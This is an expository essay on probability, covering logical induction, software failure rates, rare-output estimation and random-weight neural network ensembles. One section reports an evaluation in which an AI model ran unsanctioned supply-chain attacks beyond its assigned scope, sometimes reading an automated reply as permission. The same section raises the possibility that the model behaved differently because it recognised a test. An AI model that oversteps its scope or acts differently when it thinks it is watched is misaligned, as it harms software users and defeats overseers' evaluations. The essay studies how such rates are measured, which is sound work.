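The figure comes from Benford's law, according to which the digit d comes first with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$ in many naturally occurring collections of numbers. Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3, and six of the first twenty begin with 1. The numbers in the test are all powers of 3, but they are too sparse a selection for the proof to settle how often they begin with 1. Mathematicians only conjecture that the same frequency holds for them.

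The right overall frequency is not enough to make 0.301 the best answer. Suppose that 60% of the numbers in odd places began with 1, and none of those in even places did. The overall frequency would be 30%, but a program that answered 0.3 every time would miss an easy pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also assume that the sequence is an *irreducible pattern*. This means that if a program quickly picks out some of the sentences, the frequency of true ones among its first m picks stays close to p, within a margin that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Longer programs get a wider margin, because with enough programs some will find apparent patterns by luck. Independent tosses of a biased coin would meet this condition with probability 1.

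A program can pass the original test if its programmer simply writes 0.301 into it. The generalized test prevents this by requiring the right answer for every irreducible pattern, whatever its frequency. The 2015 paper contains an algorithm that provably passes the generalized test. To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm tries many candidate values and uses short programs to pick out classes of sentences that contain it. A candidate does well if each of these classes can be narrowed, using a second simple class, so that the already decided sentences in both are true with a frequency close to the candidate value.

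This resembles Reichenbach's way of choosing a reference class, except that the algorithm uses only classes that a short program can recognize quickly. For example, the class of places where pi has an even digit is useless to someone who has to calculate a digit to find out whether its place belongs to the class.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* extends this approach from single sequences to all the sentences of a formal language. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that sets a price for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so they read a price of 75 cents as a credence of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

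A *trader* in this market is a rule that uses the prices up to and including today's to decide how much of each sentence to buy or sell. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader designed with some knowledge of arithmetic and scepticism about the conjecture buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, at a net cost of \$2.47. The traders that matter can compute their strategy for day n in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps can grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

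Many shares concern undecided sentences, so it isn't obvious what a trader's holdings are worth. The solution is to value them in every *plausible world*. A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Before anyone has proved what the trillionth digit is, it is 2 in some plausible worlds and 7 in others, although only one value is mathematically possible. The worlds are used only to find the most and least a trader's holdings could be worth, given what deduction has shown so far. Nobody has to say in what share of them the digit is 7, as a proposal to repair nomic probability with impossible worlds would require.

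A trader *exploits* the market if the plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem first appears on the list on day 10, the trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent \$4.50 on shares that might be worthless. On day 10 its ten shares are worth \$10 and have cost \$5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

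A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends \$5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weaker version of the requirement that a Dutch book be impossible. Under it, the bookmaker who happens to know the trillionth digit no longer reveals a flaw in the market, because he wins only one bet and not an unlimited sum.

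It isn't obvious that any market can satisfy the criterion, because prices have to take account of traders who are reacting to those same prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is worth a dollar, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is worthless. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there would be no price at which they did neither. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells there is a price at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this continuity to construct a program that each day combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices that leave the supertrader with almost nothing to gain.

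### What follows for the digits of pi

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that contradicts the axioms.

Prices can reflect a pattern before anyone has proved the individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. Their theorems imply that the price on day n of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes vastly longer than n days. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to total about 1, though they may still give no indication of which output is correct.

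If nobody can find a useful pattern in a sequence of sentences, their prices approach the frequency of true ones. A sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, the fraction of true sentences approaches p. The rule may depend on the market's prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. To see why, suppose 10% of the sentences are true but their prices repeatedly fall to 8 cents. A trader who buys on those days gains about 2 cents a share on average, because pseudorandomness guarantees that about 10% of the sentences it buys are true.

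This is how the market arrives at 1/10 for a digit of pi being a 7, but it does so only for some choices of digits. A computer can find the nth digit of pi in polynomial time. If the nth sentence is "the nth digit of pi is a 7", some traders can work out the answer by day n, and the prices have to approach 0 or 1. To get 1/10, the positions of the digits have to grow much faster than the traders' computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions with the Ackermann function, whose first values here are 3, 7 and 61 and whose fourth is far too large to write out. They then have to assume that the digits in these positions are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. A proof that pi is normal would not be enough, because normality concerns the frequencies of digits across all positions, and the chosen positions are a vanishingly small share of the total.

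The Benford test relies on the same kind of assumption, that the sentences about first digits are pseudorandom with frequency $\log_{10}2$. If they are, a logical inductor's prices for them also approach 0.301. The 2015 paper left open whether one program could pass the generalized test and also settle on coherent probabilities for all sentences, including those that nobody can prove or refute. Logical inductors have properties of both kinds, although the two papers define them somewhat differently.

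All of these results are about limits, so they don't restrict what a logical inductor does on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all changed to 0 on the 23rd day is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns the right probabilities "in a timely manner" if it does so for the nth sentence by day n, once n is large enough, but their definition doesn't limit how large n may have to be. So the theory doesn't imply that anyone's credence in the trillionth digit being even should now be 1/2.

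They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time very inefficiently and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about, so it doesn't provide what Savage asked for. Some other attractive properties are impossible for any algorithm of this kind. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a true generalization, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, her credence in it should approach 1. No computable method can do this for every true generalization and also be coherent in the limit.

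### When the credence is right

If the trillionth digit is even, a credence of 1 in "even" is closer to the truth than a credence of 1/2. So anyone who thinks 1/2 is the right credence for a person who hasn't calculated the digit must judge credences by something other than how close they are to the truth about that digit.

One such standard is *calibration*. A reasoner is well calibrated if, among the claims to which she gives probability p, a share p turn out to be true. By this standard 1/2 is a good credence because about half of the known digits of pi are even. But a reasoner can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the claims. She can give 1/2 to every claim and also to its negation, since exactly one claim in each pair is true. A sensible reasoner can also look badly calibrated for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters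 of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. Someone who can't calculate these digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. But the latest cluster always makes up at least 90% of the sentences so far, so the share that are true keeps swinging between more than 90% and less than 10%.

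Calibration also brings back the reference class problem, since one has to choose which claims to count together. The trillionth digit of pi belongs to the class of all pi's digits, but also to the class of digits in places whose number is a power of ten, and to the class of digits that someone has published on a web page. Logical induction partly avoids the choice by considering every infinite class that an efficient rule can pick out. The efficiency requirement excludes the class of places with even digits, at least when the places are too remote for the traders to calculate. If the share of true sentences in an eligible class approaches a limit, the market's average price for them has to match that limit in the long run. But any one sentence belongs to infinitely many eligible classes, and the match is only guaranteed eventually, so the theorems don't determine which class should set the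 credence in a particular digit today.

A second standard is resistance to exploitation, which a credence can meet against one class of opponents and fail against a stronger one. Anyone with a table of digits could exploit a credence of 1/2 in the trillionth digit being even, but someone with only a pencil perhaps could not. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly because that class is mathematically convenient, and note that a stricter limit would give a less intelligent market that runs faster.

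The third standard is accuracy in relation to the cost of computing. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a remote set are 7s. Someone whose credence that each digit is a 7 is 0.1 has an average inaccuracy of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for a credence of 0 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Calculating the digits would reduce the inaccuracy to 0, but it takes time and money. If correctly guessing whether a digit is even wins a dollar, calculating the digit first raises the expected prize from 50 cents to a dollar, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than 50 cents. Savage thought the theory of credence should include this kind of comparison.

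Unlike calibration, the squared penalty can be applied to a single claim, but there it can reward a lucky guess. Someone who is certain on a whim that the trillionth digit of pi is even has a penalty of 0 if she is right, while a careful person with a credence of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. The careful person does better only on average, since whims that are right half the time have an average penalty of 0.5. The average depends on which questions are included, and the same question can come from different sources. A credence of 1/2 that the trillionth digit is even is a good policy for digits of pi in general, but a poor one for a quiz whose author prefers to ask about places with even digits.

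## Proportions over inputs for one fixed network

How well a credence does on average depends on where the questions come from. Their source matters even more when the probability is itself a proportion over questions, as many published probabilities about neural networks are. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this:

$$f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,\,wx).$$

The network multiplies its input x by a weight w, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and multiplies by a second weight v. If v = 2 and w = 1, it is a fact of arithmetic that the input 1 gives the output 2. Suppose the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The output is positive exactly when x is positive, so the proportion of positive outputs is 1/2. If we keep the input at 1 and draw both weights independently from the same distribution, the output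 is positive exactly when v and w are both positive, which has probability 1/4. This last number is an average over many networks, almost none of which resemble the one with weights 2 and 1.

The random numbers that a program uses to choose its output can also vary. Suppose the program prints "yes" or "no", and the score is f(x) for "yes" and 0 for "no". Programs that run language models usually turn scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their sum. For the input 1, f(x) is 2, so "yes" gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. If the program draws the word at random, it prints "yes" in about 88% of draws, even though the weights and the input are fixed.

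| Fixed | Varying | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2 and 1, input 1 | Nothing | Positive output | 1 |
| Weights 2 and 1 | Input | Positive output | 1/2 |
| Input 1 | Both weights | Positive output | 1/4 |
| Weights 2 and 1, input 1 | Random draw of the word | "Yes" | 0.88 |
| Weights 2 and 1 | Input and random draw | "Yes" | 0.64 |

### The probabilities that a model computes

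The network computes the 0.88 deterministically, so it gets the same number every time the input is 1, whether or not the program then draws a word at random. If the program always prints the word with the higher score, it prints "yes" every time, so the probability of "yes" is 1 even though the computed number is still 0.88.

A language model computes a number like this for every token in its vocabulary at each step of an answer. If the program draws tokens at random, the probability of one exact answer is the product of the numbers for its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with 0.9 each has probability 0.729. The probability that the model will behave in a certain way, such as answering a request harmfully, is the sum of these products over all answers that count as that behavior. None of the token numbers is this probability, which also depends on a rule for what counts as harmful.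 Angell and colleagues use a trained classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1, and they count answers that score 0.75 or more as harmful.

They call the resulting probability for one query its "query-risk", and distinguish it from how often harmful answers occur over a distribution of queries. They found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change its query-risk by several orders of magnitude, so the query-risk of one wording is a poor guide to what users in general will get. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, every query-risk is 0 or 1, and a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must come from variation in the queries.

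### Failing inputs and clean test runs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Ladkin and colleagues formally describe receiving an input as a step that gives a value to a special variable. It differs from the program's other steps only in that the starting state doesn't determine the value. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability for decades, attributed the uncertainty to the inputs. A deterministic program fails on a fixed set of inputs, but nobody knows when a user will supply one of them.

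Let F be the set of failing inputs, and let Q(x) be the probability that the next input is x under the expected use. The failure probability is the total weight of the failing inputs:

$$p=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x).$$

The program and the definition of a failure determine F, and the users determine Q. Suppose a payroll program fails on anyone born on 29 February. If all birth dates are equally common, p is 1/1,461. At a club for people born on that day, p is 1, although the program is the same.

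Engineers can estimate p by testing. If they draw n inputs independently from Q, the probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose all n runs succeed. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which such a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

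$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on p is about 0.0003. If p were higher, fewer than one in twenty test series of this length would have no failures.

How confident this bound should make someone that p is below 0.0003 depends on what they believed before the test. Someone who started out regarding all values of p as equally likely would end up with almost exactly 95% credence, but someone with good reason to expect a faulty program should be less confident. The bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, that nobody changes the program afterwards, and that the testers notice every failure. Running a deterministic program 10,000 times on one input would only show that it works on that input.

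The bound is weak where failures are rare and use is heavy. A model with a failure probability of 0.0003 that received a million queries a day would fail about 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, which safety standards demand of some aircraft systems. By the same formula, establishing that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

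### What an evaluation rate is a proportion of

The failures people look for in language models are now often actions. On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its title limits the finding to "unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

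The 29.2% is a proportion of runs in AISI's own simulated environment. The attacks were on software outside the scope of the security test the model was supposed to carry out. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The number is therefore neither a proportion of users' requests nor the probability that GPT-6 Astra will attack someone when a member of the public uses it.

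Complete attacks became only occasional when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. The model also often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A different reply might have changed the percentage. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. If so, even an exact copy of a real situation would give the wrong rate if the model could find signs that it was a copy.

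The percentages are also estimates from a limited number of runs, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 attacks and 3 attacks. With 48 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the first rate would be about 18% to 43%. For GPT-5.5, no attacks in 48 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, close to the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

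The model with the lower rate on one distribution of tasks may have the higher rate on another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in that simulation, but it completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's test. The two tests counted different behaviours, so the results don't contradict each other. Anyone who asks which model is safer still has to specify the tasks.

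Sometimes the testers themselves are mistaken about the conditions. In a later AISI test called Zero Energy, models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that an error in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The 12 out of 12 is therefore a proportion of runs that start with this advantage, and AISI had meant to measure runs without it. Even for runs with the advantage, 12 successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 22% at 95% confidence. (The 3/n shortcut gives 25%, because it is less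 accurate for small n.)

Another AISI exercise covered 122 runs, but these involved seven models and two simulated networks. A percentage pooled over all 122 would depend on how many runs each model had, and might not match any one model's rate.

### Estimating rare outputs

Counting runs works for a rate of 29.2% but not for one in a billion. Wu and Hilton call the task of estimating such probabilities *low probability estimation*. It requires a model M, a precisely specified input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of outputs, and the aim is to estimate

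$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

without the huge number of runs that counting would take. In their experiments, C is the property of being one particular token, and the program always takes the top-scoring one.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another Python code fragments that end in a colon, and a third Spanish text fragments. In every distribution, the tokens of an input are independent of each other. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They selected 256 tokens that the model produced with a frequency between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs per estimate. With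 so few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

Two of their four methods use *importance sampling*. For example, the toy network's output is above 10 only if the input is above 5, which has a probability of about $2.9\times10^{-7}$ under the standard normal distribution. Plain sampling would need about 3.5 million inputs for each success. We can instead draw inputs from the same bell curve shifted to centre on 5, so that about half of them succeed, and weight each success by the input's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. An input just above 5 counts as about 1/270,000 of a success. The average of these weights, with failures counted as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the original probability.

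The difficulty with language models is finding a good replacement distribution. Wu and Hilton compared these methods:

- **Independent-token importance sampling** makes each input token more or less common according to how much it raises the target's score on average.
- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target score, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.
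- **Quadratic logit decomposition** (QLD) records the model's internal numbers just before the final scores, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. About 65,000 records give over four billion combinations.
- **Gaussian logit difference** assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve, and reads off the probability that the gap closes.

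Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. Of the importance sampling methods, the independent-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. QLD still interests Wu and Hilton because it can give a positive estimate without finding any input that produces the target, which makes it a step towards estimating without samples.

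How to score the estimates turned out to be a problem of its own. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of 0 gets an infinite penalty, and the methods often gave 0. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that these true probabilities would not be available in a real application. It introduces a penalty that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

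Without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates on the same models and distributions often fell to 0 for the rarest tokens, and QLD became the strongest of the older methods. A new method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more, since it tends to overestimate. So the best method depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The true values are also imprecise for the lowest probabilities, since a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

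The new method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In the toy network, one input in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, and four more such steps lead to 4.75. About 29% of the inputs above 4.75 also exceed 5. Multiplying these proportions gives $0.1^6\times0.29$, or $2.9\times10^{-7}$, and no step requires estimating a probability below 0.1. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to whole answers, using only a model's replies. They tested twelve models for excessively long answers and ten of these also for endless repetition. Some of their estimates needed as few as 200 runs.

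*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks on which models are almost always right. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million queries, while one at 99.999% fails 10 times. The paper's method relies on the observation that failures follow systematic patterns, so a modest number of runs can show where to look for more failures.

### Which inputs count as plausible

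All these methods need an input distribution, and Wu and Hilton stipulate theirs. A program draws Spanish fragments independently of one another, and no user writes prompts that way. Once the distribution is defined, the probability of a given token is a mathematical fact about the distribution and the network, so a survey of users could not refute it. Eshra and colleagues explicitly define the probability as a property of the tested model and the prompt distribution together. They generate prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into text with a fixed procedure based on a second language model. Replacing the second model changed the estimates substantially, and they advise against reading the results as "estimates of deployment prevalence".

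In Pollock's theory, the corresponding choice is the reference property G in prob(F/G). If G is the property of being a string of 33 tokens from a given vocabulary, the set of such strings is finite and the same in every world. The nomic probability is then the share of these strings that produce the output, as with the places of pi. But almost all such strings are gibberish, so this share is of little use for estimating how often people will get harmful answers.

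"Is a question that someone asks this network" is a more useful reference property, but the laws of physics don't seem to fix the proportion, just as they don't seem to fix the proportion of Slavic men who are lactose intolerant. They allow worlds in which most users are chemists, and others in which most are children doing homework. "Is a plausible question" doesn't help, because a plausible question is one that people are reasonably likely to ask, and that relies on the probabilities we wanted to define. Narrowing the property to questions from users like the present ones makes the proportion better defined, and samples can help estimate it.

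A stipulated distribution can also become part of a physical reference property. If someone builds a device that generates prompts according to Wu and Hilton's recipe, being a prompt from a device of that build is a property like being a toss of a coin of a certain build. The nomic probability should then agree with the stipulated probability if the device works as intended.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI predicts a new model's behavior from recent conversations between users and an existing model. After removing identifying details, OpenAI keeps the beginning of each conversation and has the new model write the next reply. The share of replies with a given fault is the prediction of how common that fault will be after release. This is statistical induction, combined with an assumption that future users will resemble past ones.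 The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. This is good evidence for the assumption, but trends are easier to predict than rates, and the method cannot measure very rare faults without a very large number of conversations.

If the users do change, the old claim is still true of the old distribution, but it no longer supports the same expectations, much as the reader's 95% figure for front-page reports stays correct after she learns about the anonymous source. The probability of a rare event can change greatly. In the toy network, the probability of an output above 10 is $2.9\times10^{-7}$ for standard normal inputs. If the standard deviation of the inputs doubles to 2 and the weights stay the same, the probability rises to 0.0062, more than 20,000 times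 as high.

There is a limit to the damage if the new use is not too different. Suppose no input is more than K times as common in the new use as it was in testing. Then the total weight of the failing inputs can't grow by more than a factor of K either:

$$p_{\text{new}}\le K\cdot p_{\text{test}}.$$

With K = 10, the bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 clean runs becomes 0.003. No such K exists if users send inputs that could never have come up in testing. An attacker who has found one failing input can send it every time, making the failure probability 1.

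Wu and Hilton mention a possible response to models that might behave well only during testing. One could choose a distribution that gives some probability to every input that could occur after release, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. A probability of exactly 0 would rule out the catastrophe for all of these inputs. A very small estimate would be much less reassuring, because an attacker would need only one catastrophic input. If the distribution were uniform over all strings of 33 tokens from the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, a single catastrophic string would contribute less than $10^{-154}$ to the total.

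## Random-weight ensembles and the particular network

When we drew both of the toy network's weights at random, the input 1 gave a positive output with probability 1/4. This probability describes a *random-weight ensemble*, the collection of networks we get by drawing the weights of one design at random. Much of the mathematical theory of neural networks concerns such ensembles, because training usually starts from random weights and an ensemble is often easier to analyse than any single member. To apply this theory to a particular network, we have to reason from the ensemble to the individual, as Herman's doctor reasons from Slavic men to Herman.

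### Averages over inputs and averages over weights

A *quenched average* is an average over inputs with the weights held fixed. An *annealed average* here means an average over the random choice of weights. Physicists borrowed both words from metalworking, where quenching a hot metal freezes its atoms in place and annealing gives them time to rearrange.

The toy network's output is v·max(0, wx). If v and w are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the annealed average output is 0 for every input, because v is as likely to be negative as positive. If we fix the weights and draw x from the same distribution, the quenched average is

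$$\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]=\frac{v\,|w|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For v = 2 and w = 1 this is $2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.80. The two averages are consistent, because the mean of the quenched averages over all networks in the ensemble is again 0, though the quenched averages of individual networks vary with a standard deviation of 0.40.

One might hope that large networks are more alike. We can check by giving the toy network n hidden units, each with its own pair of random weights:

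$$f_n(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\max(0,\,w_jx).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the typical size of the output the same as n grows. The table compares two quenched averages, the mean output and the mean square of the hidden units' values. The number after ± is the standard deviation across networks.

| Hidden units | Mean output | Mean square of hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 0.40 | 0.5 ± 0.71 |
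| 100 | 0 ± 0.40 | 0.5 ± 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.40 | 0.5 ± 0.007 |

The mean square *concentrates*, meaning that in a wide network it is almost certain to be close to its average over the ensemble. Anyone who knows the ensemble therefore knows the approximate mean square of nearly every wide network in it. The mean output doesn't concentrate, because a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean 0 typically has a size of around $\sqrt n$, so dividing it by $\sqrt n$ gives a typical size that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

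Probabilities can fail to concentrate too. The graph of $f_n$ consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In a wide random network, each line is equally likely to lie above or below the axis, independently of the other. The annealed probability of a positive output is therefore 1/2 for any input except 0. But the proportion of inputs with a positive output is 1 in a quarter of the networks, 0 in another quarter, and 1/2 in the rest. The annealed probability therefore differs from the actual proportion in half of the networks, however wide they are.

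### What theory says about wide random networks

Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves a general result of this kind for networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The weights are drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0, finite moments and a variance inversely proportional to the width, and the constants added at each unit are normally distributed. Under mild conditions on the function each unit applies, the network's output approaches a *Gaussian process* as the hidden layers widen without limit and the number of layers stays fixed. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.

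The proof starts by fixing the values in the last hidden layer. Each output is then a sum of many independent random terms, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Its variance depends on the layer only through the average of a fixed function of each unit's value. Hanin calls such averages "collective observables", and the mean square in the table is an example. The units in deeper layers are not quite independent, but their dependence is weak enough that in a wide network these averages are close to their expected values. The variance is therefore nearly the same in every wide network, although the outputs still differ from one network to the next.

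Results about infinitely wide networks can be misleading when applied to real networks, which have finite width. Hanin points out that two outputs of a random network are not independent at any finite width, because both depend on the same hidden units. Radford Neal, who studied networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, had written that the outputs are independent because the weights leading into them are independent.

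Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) turned this approach into a theory of finite networks by starting from infinite width and adding corrections in powers of 1/n. The corrections matter because infinitely wide networks of this kind cannot learn new internal representations of their inputs, and real ones do. The size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width. The outputs are nearly normal when this ratio is small, but when it is large, networks with the same design differ so much from one random start to another that the ensemble has no simple description.

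### Estimating one network's average from its weights

Most of this theory fixes an input and averages over weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead take the weights of one particular network and estimate its mean output over normally distributed inputs, which is a quenched average. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network of the kind Hanin studies. The team works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the behavior of neural networks from their weights. Wilson Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton, though Hilton worked on both papers.

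The usual way to estimate a network's mean output is to run it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead describe the input distribution by its *cumulants* and calculate approximately how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones, which are all 0 for a normal distribution, measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

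For the toy network, the calculation is exact. The input x is standard normal, so wx is normal with standard deviation |w|. Replacing its negative values with 0 gives a mean of $|w|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and multiplying by v gives 0.80 for the weights 2 and 1. With more hidden layers, the sums that reach the later layers are no longer exactly normal, so the method is approximate. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

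Wu and colleagues prove that this can beat sampling. Suppose we want a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and running each of them through a network of width n takes about $n^2$ steps, so the comparison is

$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\qquad\text{best cumulant method: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

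The theorem assumes that the weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n, that the number of layers is fixed, and that each unit applies a polynomial to its input. It also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most about $1/n^2$ but not to shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For larger errors, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used networks with the more common rule of replacing negative numbers with 0. They obtained nearly exact answers by running about 17 billion inputs through each network, and compared the methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions of their method had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached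 4. They conjecture that its squared error grows as $(L/n)^K$, where L/n is again the ratio of depth (the number of hidden layers) to width. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. Counting operations also makes the method look somewhat better than measuring running time would, because in the current programs a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it outputs 1 if a certain sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the mean output a probability. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than always guessing 0 when the probability is below 1/5,695. Their method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or about two in a million.

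This estimate is for one network, but its accuracy is measured as an average over the ensemble. If the mean squared error over random networks is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then at most 1% of the networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$, since a larger share would push the average above $\varepsilon^2$. The theorem does not identify which networks those are.

### From nearly all networks to this one

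Someone who applies the method to a particular network therefore relies on a statistical syllogism:

1. This network's weights are a random draw from the ensemble.
2. For at least 99% of random draws, the estimate is within $10\varepsilon$ of the true mean.
3. So the estimate for this network is within $10\varepsilon$ of the true mean.

If an engineer has just drawn the weights and knows nothing else about them, this is a good inference, no worse than expecting dropped keys to fall. But networks with random weights are useless in practice, so the engineer will usually want to know about a trained one.

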